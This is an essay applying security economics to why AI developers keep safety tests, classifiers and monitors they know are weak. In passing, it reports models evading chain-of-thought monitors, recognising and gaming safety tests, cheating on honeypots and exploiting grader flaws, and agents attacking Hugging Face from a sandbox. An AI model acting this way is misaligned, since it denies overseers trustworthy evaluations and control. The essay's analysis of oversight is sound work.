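# Why organizations keep AI safety controls they know are weak

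## What a weak control is and how economics explains its survival

Companies that train general-purpose AI models (*developers*), such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, test the models for dangerous abilities, limit what the models will do, monitor them in use and publish rules for handling the risks. A *control* is any measure like these that is meant to reduce the chance or size of harm. A *weak control* reduces harm much less than its users claim, or much less than a feasible alternative would. Developers sometimes keep using a control that they themselves have called weak. Banks and software buyers did much the same decades earlier, and attempts to explain why gave rise to security economics, the study of how incentives shape protection.

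One small example is a biology test that the biosecurity organization SecureBio built and Anthropic runs on its models. In the test, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but pass the checks that gene synthesis companies run on their orders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens. Like earlier cards, it also reports Anthropic's growing doubt that the scores reveal much about whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader can reject a valid approach and pass a design that would never yield a working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test from later cards and published this result "for completeness".

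Anthropic did not rely on this score, which was the only reassuring result from its three automated evaluations for the threat. On the other two, Mythos 5.1 exceeded the level that Anthropic considers notable. The company was also already treating the model as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and protecting it accordingly. Still, it kept running and publishing a test that it had distrusted for several releases.

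The computer scientist Ross Anderson observed in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that managers often buy products they know are second-rate or even defective, as long as the supplier is a big name, because this makes them less likely to be fired when something goes wrong. Anderson added that corporate lawyers praise this as due diligence rather than condemn it as fraud.

### The main kinds of control

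An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to judge the model's risk. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice virology questions with images. Experts average 0.221 on it, and Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1.

A *safeguard* limits what a model does or whom it helps. Developers train models to refuse some requests, restrict access to vetted customers, and place classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) between the user and the model. Classifiers for Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and AI engineering. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagged prompts got an answer from a weaker model instead of Fable 5, or a refusal.

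Monitoring means checking what a model does while it works. OpenAI monitors every use of its GPT-6 Astra model as an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The monitors examine the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and alert a security team that can interrupt risky activity.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each risk level. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). OpenAI's, called the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without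 human help. Astra reached that level, so the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company.

A *third-party evaluator* is an outside body that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. The *relying party* is whoever acts on the result of a test, such as a customer, a regulator or the public. The relying party often neither runs the test nor pays for it.

### Not knowing, having nothing better, and choosing not to change

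An organization with a weak control may not know that the control is weak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The headline of a Next Web article, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, indicates the scale of such a lapse. Ignorance is enough to explain why nobody repaired the gap, though incentives might still explain how hard anyone looked for it.

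An organization may also know that a control is weak and keep it because it has nothing better. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the third-party evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's argument in early 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of the relevant evaluations had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic therefore rested its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a survey is weak evidence for a claim about catastrophic risk, but a developer whose tests have saturated can't switch to harder ones that don't exist yet.

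OpenAI also uses monitoring that it knows is imperfect. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to, and that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI extended the monitoring anyway and said the results showed a need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Those methods are still under development, and in the meantime an imperfect monitor probably catches more than no monitor would.

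The remaining possibility is that the organization knows its control is weak, could do better, and doesn't. This is harder to show, because it requires evidence of what the organization believed and what it could have done. In the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" at AI labs. If the labs already had safeguards for public use, they had a better option than running the same models internally without them. But Chan and Manning give no count and no reason, and at least one developer has done the opposite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company applied safeguards to all internal use of Astra in which the model could operate tools, and paused work that did not comply.

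The three situations can be very hard to tell apart from outside. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of 179 significant-risk findings. In each instance, the company may have missed the finding, had no remedy, or had a remedy and not used it. Only the last possibility needs an economic explanation, which Anderson's field set out to supply.

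### Where security economics came from

In the 1990s most specialists treated insecurity as a technical problem, to be solved with better cryptography, firewalls and intrusion detection. That view did not explain why American banks spent less on security than British ones although they bore more of the cost of card fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls putting this puzzle to the economist Hal Varian around May 2000. Varian attributed it to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. British law shielded banks, so they grew careless.

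Anderson put the idea in a textbook and then in the 2001 paper, which he presented that December to about 17 listeners. The paper's thesis is that insecurity "is at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to missing technology. The first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security followed at Berkeley in June 2002. Anderson acknowledges that an American research council had pointed to market failure in security as early as 1991, and that others had published scattered observations since.

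Microsoft's Windows NT had access controls, but application developers could easily bypass them. In the paper, Anderson attributed this to the market rather than to careless engineers. An operating system becomes more valuable as more people write software for it, so a company trying to make its system the standard has to please those programmers, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson therefore considered it perfectly rational to ship early and fix the flaws by version 3.

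The question of who bears the harm is as important as who makes the decision. Varian noted that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine from attack, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon. Economists call the harm to Amazon an *externality*, a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it. A second standard idea is *information asymmetry*, in which the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. This can drive good products out of a market altogether.

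Anderson argued from examples and did not measure how much insecurity each cause produces, so "at least as much" is a judgment. His thesis also does not imply that every weakness is a failure, because some level of insecurity is optimal. Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), points out that consumers could eliminate online banking fraud by giving up online banking, but they would be worse off. Problems arise when the party choosing the level of insecurity does not bear the losses from it.

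Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies this reasoning to AI, noting that the incentives in the two fields can have a similar structure. The paper models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains with each firm over the fee. Safer models reduce the firms' accident costs, which fall with the amount of safety training data according to the formula the economists Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of security breaches. The provider does not recover all of that saving through the fee, so it may spend too little on safety. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophes.

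### A rule for when an organization will switch

These ideas fit into one inequality. It is a simplification made here to keep the explanations apart, and does not come from the literature. An organization replaces a weak control with a better one only if

*a × d × L > S + U + V*

The left side is what the organization expects to gain from the better control. L is the total harm, to everyone, if the event the control should prevent happens. The organization believes the better control would cut the probability of that harm by d, and it bears a share a of the harm. The right side is what the organization gives up by switching. S is the *switching cost*, the one-off cost of replacing the control, including any delay to a product. U is the increase in *running cost*, which is the continuing cost of a control in money, computation, time and lost usefulness. V is the loss of *recognition value*,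 which is what an organization gains because others accept a control as proof of care, whether or not it works. All the terms cover the same period.

Suppose that a failure would do $1 billion of harm (L), that a better control would make it 2 percentage points less likely (d = 0.02), and that the firm would bear a tenth of the damage (a = 0.1). Switching to the better control would save society an expected 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million, of which the firm would save $2 million. If S + U + V comes to $5 million, the firm keeps the weak control, even if nobody in the firm is stupid or malicious.

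The firm would switch if it bore more than a quarter of the harm, if it believed that the better control cut the probability by more than 5 points, or if the whole change cost it less than $2 million. The $5 million might consist of $2 million for S, $1 million for U and $2 million for V. The lost recognition, V, hurts the firm, but society as a whole loses little if customers merely take their trust to a rival. On that assumption, the switch would cost society $3 million and save it $20 million. Keeping the weak control therefore spares the firm a net loss of $3 million but deprives society of a net gain of $17 million. If S and U had come to $25 million, though, keeping it would have been right for society as well as the firm.

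The explanations for why weak controls survive each work mainly through one term:

| Term | What would make the organization keep the weak control | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| a | It bears little of the harm | Externalities and the rules on who pays |
| d | It doubts or never hears that the control is weak | The handling of warnings inside a developer |
| S | Replacement is expensive or delays a product | The cost of replacing a test or safeguard |
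| U | The better control is slower, dearer or more annoying | Inconvenience to users and staff |
| V | Others already accept the weak control | Outsiders who can't judge quality; checklists and legal duties |

The boundaries are not exact. When customers cannot tell a strong control from a weak one, V stays higher, and a falls because they will not punish a firm for the weak one. The case for keeping a weak control depends on the whole inequality, with society's costs and benefits in place of the firm's.

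The inequality also separates the three situations described earlier. An organization that does not know its control is weak sees no gain from changing it, so its d is close to zero whatever the true value. If no better control exists, S has to include the research to invent one. An organization that knows its control is weak and could adopt a better one has a d well above zero and a manageable S, but still finds the right side larger.

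Sometimes the right side is small, and developers do switch. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, it reports both an older and a newer version. OpenAI thinks score differences on the older version are close to being mostly noise, and it recommends the newer one for measuring progress. Adding a control without removing the old one preserves any recognition the old one has, but it requires running both.

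Real developers don't fit the rule's assumptions that an organization decides as one person and has a figure for every term. Anderson's manager bought from the big supplier to protect their own job, and the company's calculation might have given a different answer. For rare catastrophes, d and L are guesses, and two people in the same company could defend figures that differ by a factor of a hundred.

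## Evidence that AI developers keep controls they know are weak

Outside researchers regularly publish tests in which an AI model helps with something dangerous or its safeguards fail. In a November 2026 Belfer Center study, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined what companies do about such results. They collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

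The first screening excluded most of these. To be included, a finding had to be an adverse empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and it had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the leading developers' own public safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 also met predetermined criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. This meant a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found one for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86%).

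The share of problems left unfixed may be lower than that percentage. The 154 would include any problem that a company fixed by retraining its model without telling anyone, and any for which it announced a new safeguard without crediting the researchers who prompted it. Companies can have good reasons not to disclose a fix, since describing it may show attackers where to look. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 of 179 (43%) would still be open. They might have fixed more than that, or hardly any. The authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

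The study also counts findings rather than controls. One weak safeguard can produce many findings, and a finding about what a model can do doesn't by itself mean that a safeguard failed. So 86% is closer to the share of serious warnings after which an outsider can't tell whether anything changed. It doesn't measure the share of weak controls that developers keep.

Governments rarely forced developers to act on adverse findings. The paper documents some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, similar to those in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance.

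There is even less public evidence about Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to only 31 models, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. These companies, too, may have run tests privately.

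### Tests that models have outgrown

Developers' own reports are better evidence of what developers know, because a company that calls its test inadequate has noticed the problem. Often the problem is saturation, which means that models score near the top of the test. Many tests for dangerous abilities are meant to rule a danger out. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses won't be much help to someone trying to build one. But answering questions is easier than making a weapon, so a high score leaves the danger uncertain, and the developer needs other evidence before it can call the model safe.

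Anthropic reached that point with LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company called its LAB-Bench test saturated and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, points out in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) that when Anthropic used the test again for its next generation of models, Claude 4, it did not repeat the warning or mention having given it. It stated only that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic was more open about its doubts over the DNA-design test described earlier.

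OpenAI made a similar admission about its o3 model in 2025. It ran four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and observed that the first "is reaching saturation". On the others, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them in its "High" risk category. The scores could not show whether the models had reached that level, and Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never explained how it decided they had not.

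Tests of this kind were still in use in late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-sciences research, has sections on biorisk knowledge, laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting. Four more sections cover tasks closer to research, such as predicting how a protein will function.

OpenAI has since made it easier to see which tests it relies on. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides biology tests into those used to assess "High" capability, those used to assess "Critical" capability, and "additional informational assessments". A saturated test in the last group does less harm than one used to support a conclusion about safety.

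The same card describes some newer tests, and Turner (2026) quotes the descriptions at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. The model can't have memorized the results because they are private, but with only 21 of them, a few lucky guesses could change the score. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. A third test, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. OpenAI calls all three exploratory, which suggests that they supplement the older tests for now.

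Some of what remains in system cards may be there mainly for the record. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews them, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he tries to skip the many items that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but contain no surprises. This is one reader's impression, and a good test can still produce an unsurprising result.

Developers can respond to an inconclusive test with caution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Anthropic was less cautious when it relied on its staff survey to conclude that a model could not automate research.

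### Tests that models recognize

A test can also fail because the model detects or guesses that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

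OpenAI compared how agents behaved in some of its own safety tests with similar decisions they made in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The tests give an agent a long task and place something in its way, such as a warning or a restriction, to see whether it responds safely. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved more safely because they knew they were being tested.

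Hsu and Arnesen then tried to explain the gap. It was largest for the models whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the evaluation's purpose made a large difference, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the success rate in opposite directions.

A test that makes models look less safe than they are can still cause problems. If the score depends on what the model believes the test is about, a developer could improve it without changing how the model behaves in real use, and the test could also make models look safer than they are. OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between behavior in tests and in real use. This doesn't fix the tests, but it gives the company a way to notice when their results are misleading.

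An outside experiment on an Anthropic model found the more worrying kind of error, in which a test can understate how often a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a task in which testers plant an obvious opportunity to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the testers told the model, in one extra line at the start of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

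Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task. peralice tentatively concludes that the two models take advantage of weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding recognizable traps. Honeypots alone would have made the newer model look far more honest. The work took only a couple of days, and the before-and-after comparison covers a single environment, which peralice chose because an earlier study had suggested it would be informative.

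The two studies may be consistent, although they seem to disagree about whether telling a model that it is in a test matters. peralice's extra line also hinted at what the test was measuring, and in OpenAI's experiment it was information about the test's purpose that changed the results.

Honeypots are still in use. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes one in a set of difficult hacking problems. The card also covers *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be judged instead of just doing the task, and external alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. It also describes a simulation of deployment that uses internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to forecast misbehavior. A simulation built from real work should be harder for a model to recognize than an artificial trap.

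Companies report their models' results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as intended. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is hard to tell from these results whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. According to her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), companies also don't make standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute.

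### Outside reviews of the developers' reports

Most leading developers publish documentation of their safety tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) observe in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that this makes outside review possible. Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main conclusion was that the companies usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

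Google DeepMind judged that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model did not have dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison and did not say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. OpenAI said its models did not succeed "sufficiently" on professional-level hacking challenges, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without using the internet, and OpenAI did not specify what would count as sufficient.

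Stein-Perlman also criticized the companies' *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but it had scored 0.51 in an earlier test by METR. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. When researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

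Even the number of attempts allowed greatly affects a model's score. A model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts at its AI research tasks, but later reported results from one. Google DeepMind also began with a single attempt on its only test of AI research ability, and its model scored about 0.15. It later corrected this weak measurement by recalculating the score with several attempts, which gave about 0.72.

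Stein-Perlman describes the elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. One reader objected that the companies' high thresholds are probably necessary, because tests of this kind don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, and a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use in practice. That may well have been right about the models of 2025. If so, releasing them was justified, but the tests contributed little to the decision. The same reader agreed that Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning.

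The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public documents and news reports up to June 3 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, using absolute standards and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

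| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

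The risk assessment grades are the most relevant here because they concern the tests that companies ran. No company had conducted a *human uplift trial* on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much difference a model makes by having some people attempt a task with its help and others without it. Almost no company had obtained an independent review of its evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

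The reviewers complained that thresholds in safety frameworks are rarely quantitative, so it is unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Earlier editions of the Index had found the same weakness, and five companies have since published or updated their frameworks, so they had an opportunity to fix it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did make other changes, weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable alternative.

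The grades call for some caution, partly because the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies disclose and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The Belfer Center had the same difficulty. A few indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. In the information-sharing domain, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Those items don't affect the risk assessment grades, but a C+ still summarizes expert opinion and doesn't measure how much harm a company's controls prevent.

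### Weakness shown, admitted and left in place

Showing that a developer knowingly keeps a weak control requires evidence that the control is weak, that the developer knows it, and that the developer still uses it. Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence of all three. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The attack exposed a weakness, but it doesn't by itself establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about it beforehand.

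| Control | Weakness shown | Weakness admitted | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench biology test (Anthropic) | Scores too high to rule out danger | Yes, in the Sonnet 3.7 report | Yes, and the Claude 4 report omitted the warning |
| DNA-design test (Anthropic) | Grader can reject valid designs and pass useless ones | Yes, in successive cards | For several releases; Anthropic plans to drop it |
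| Agent safety tests (OpenAI) | Behavior differs from real use | Yes, in November 2026 | Too early to tell; OpenAI is starting to track the gap |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (OpenAI) | The model can sometimes evade it on instruction | Yes | Yes, and extended while other methods are under development |
| Thresholds without numbers (several developers) | In the judgment of expert reviewers | Not established | Yes, across several editions of the Index |
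| Controls behind the Belfer Center's 154 findings | By outside tests, in at least some cases | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two rows are the clearest cases. In both, the developer ran the weak test alongside others, and neither case shows that Anthropic would have decided differently without the weak test. The row with the 154 findings, the largest number in the evidence, has the most unknowns.

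The table doesn't show whether a better test was available. Human uplift trials are probably the best candidate. They measure how much a model helps people do a harmful task, which multiple-choice questions measure only indirectly. They are also feasible, since Anthropic reported an uplift experiment for Claude 4 in 2025. A year later, none of the nine companies in the Index had run one on its flagship model. The companies may have had good reasons, because a trial takes time and human participants, and adds little if the developer already treats the model as dangerous and protects it accordingly. But in this case the developers can't have kept the easier tests for lack of a known alternative.

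## Who bears the harm when a control fails

A developer saves money by skipping a human uplift trial. If its model later helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never did business with the developer. In the rule for switching controls, *a* is the share of the harm that the organization bears, so *a* is small in this case. Security researchers first became interested in that share because of a puzzle about cash machines.

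### Cash machines and the burden of proof

When a customer disputes a withdrawal from a cash machine, either the customer or the bank has to take the loss. In the United States, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which Anderson considered almost impossible, since the bank owned the machines, the software and the records.

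Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security than European banks.

British banks spent more on preventing losses, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that a bank that escapes the losses will spend less. They seem to have spent the money badly. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, suggest that British bank staff became lazy because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The banks may also have learned very little about where their systems were failing, because they could dismiss complaints about disputed withdrawals instead of having to refund them and seeing the losses in their own accounts. If so, liability also affects *d*, the organization's belief about how much a better control would help.

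The comparison covers a few countries whose banks probably differed in other ways too, and Anderson and Moore say only that moral hazard "may have been" the cause. But the pattern recurs in laws on digital signatures, which moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system to the person whose signature it appeared to be. Many banks also used the move online to pass on to customers risks that the banks had carried with cheques. Legal theorists have long held that liability should go to whoever can best manage the risk, and a bank customer can do almost nothing about the bank's software.

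### Harm to strangers

Varian's example of a computer owner who would pay $100 for protection but hardly $1 to protect Amazon is based on a real episode in early 2000. Attackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The sites could not easily block the traffic because it came from so many places. The owners of the hijacked computers could have prevented the attack, but they lost little from it.

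Anderson compares this to a village common on which a hundred peasants graze sheep. A peasant who adds a sheep gets nearly all the benefit, while the other ninety-nine each get slightly worse grass, so peasants keep adding sheep until the grass is gone. Varian proposed making network operators pay the cost of the floods of traffic that came from their networks. An operator could then press its customers to install protective software, or include the software in the subscription. This would work even if computer owners never cared about attacks on Amazon.

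Protection can also help strangers, and then people buy too little of it for the same reason. Anderson and Moore cite a study of Lojack, a system for preventing car theft. Once enough car owners in a city had installed it, dealing in stolen cars became too risky and theft plummeted, so drivers without Lojack got much of the benefit without paying for it.

AI safeguards differ in the same way. A company that puts a chatbot on its website will pay for one that doesn't insult customers or invent refund policies. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help someone attack a third party. Demand from buyers can therefore lead to good controls against the first kind of failure but do little about the second.

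### How much a firm should spend

The accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of security spending in 2002. Let *v* be the chance of a breach if a firm spends nothing more on security, and let *F* be what a breach would cost the firm. Its expected loss is then *v × F*. If the firm spends an amount *z*, the chance of a breach falls to *p(z)*. Each extra dollar reduces the chance by less than the dollar before, and no finite amount brings it all the way to zero. The firm chooses *z* to maximize its expected net benefit:

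*(v − p(z)) × F − z*

It should stop at the point where one more dollar of spending would cut the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Where that point lies depends on the shape of *p(z)*, and Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of functions:

*p(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β* and *p(z) = v^(αz + 1)*

The constants α and β describe how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

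In an example from the first family, α and β both equal 1 and *z* is in millions of dollars. A firm starts with a 40% chance of a breach that would cost $40 million, so its expected loss is $16 million. Once it has spent *z*, another dollar reduces its expected loss by 16/(*z* + 1)² dollars. That reduction falls to one dollar when *z* is 3, so the firm spends $3 million, or 19% of its initial expected loss, and the chance of a breach drops to 10%.

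Suppose the breach still does $40 million of damage, but three quarters of it falls on other people. The firm's own expected loss is $4 million, and another dollar of spending saves it only 4/(*z* + 1)² dollars, so it stops spending at $1 million.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Firm spends | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to everyone | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
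| All | $3 million | 10% | $4 million | $7 million |
| A quarter | $1 million | 20% | $8 million | $9 million |
| A sixteenth or less | Nothing | 40% | $16 million | $16 million |

The firm that bears a quarter of the loss saves $1 million on balance by spending $1 million rather than $3 million, but this adds $3 million to everyone else's expected losses. For a firm that bears a sixteenth of the loss or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

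Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added these outside losses to the model. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the 37% ceiling then applies to private and external losses combined. For the firm that bears a quarter of the damage, 37% of the total is $5.9 million, which is more than its own expected loss of $4 million. The firm could therefore spend more on security than it expects to lose and still spend too little for society.

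Real firms do seem to leave out losses that fall on others. For *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a report to the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior executives about how they set security budgets. The executives mostly expressed risk as an expected loss, as in the model, and gave little if any consideration to externalities.

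The well-known 37% figure doesn't hold for every function that satisfies the model's original assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed one for which the best spending comes arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition pushes it close to 100%. Willemson also points out that there's no reason to think any function in the two original families describes a real system. Later mathematicians extended the 37% result to a large class of functions, but not to all.

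The model also has no attacker who reacts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes one and reports that the original model generally understates the spending a firm needs, and that a rational defender may spend as much as the whole potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that the original model is also static, with a constant probability of attack and a constant loss. This describes AI poorly, because a new AI model can change both within months.

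None of this affects the comparison in the table much. As long as extra spending has diminishing returns, bearing less of the loss will never make a firm want to spend more.

### Model providers and the firms that use them

A developer often sells its model to other companies, which offer it to the public, so accidents hurt those companies first. Tsoy finds that the developer still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the buyers.

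In Tsoy's model, after the firms agree a fee with the provider, they decide how much safety training to add for their own use, and then how much to produce. In one of the paper's examples, competing travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

The provider has already paid for its safety training before an agency negotiates with it, so the agency has no reason to pay the training's full value. With subscription fees, the provider gets a share of the gain equal to its bargaining power. Suppose this share is one half and the benefit of the provider's data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. Then, in cases where the firms also do some safety training, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.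 The agencies would be willing to pay it jointly to do more, but separate negotiations give them no way to arrange this.

Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect and leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. An agency that cuts its accident costs can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but for the industry those customers have only moved from one agency to another. With five agencies whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), cutting one agency's cost per unit by a dollar is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry.

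The industry's profit does not include harm to customers or bystanders, so a firm can exceed the level of safety training that maximizes that profit and still do too little for the people its chatbot injures. Competition also shrinks the profits that make safety worth paying for, so adding competitors can reduce total safety training even while each firm stays above the industry's optimum.

In an appendix, Tsoy considers what happens when the provider shares legal responsibility for accidents. If a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, total investment in safety does not change, because the provider raises its fees by enough to cover the liability, leaving everyone as well off as before. Adding new liability does change behavior, usually for the better, unless most of the accident costs would remain no matter how much training anyone did.

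That seems to contradict the cash machine case, where it mattered a great deal who was liable, but Tsoy's provider and firms know what they are buying and can bargain over it. A British bank customer could not negotiate a lower fee in return for accepting the risk of fraud, and the victim of an AI-assisted crime has no contract with anybody. Moving liability from victims to the supply chain could therefore achieve a lot, even though moving it around within the chain may achieve little.

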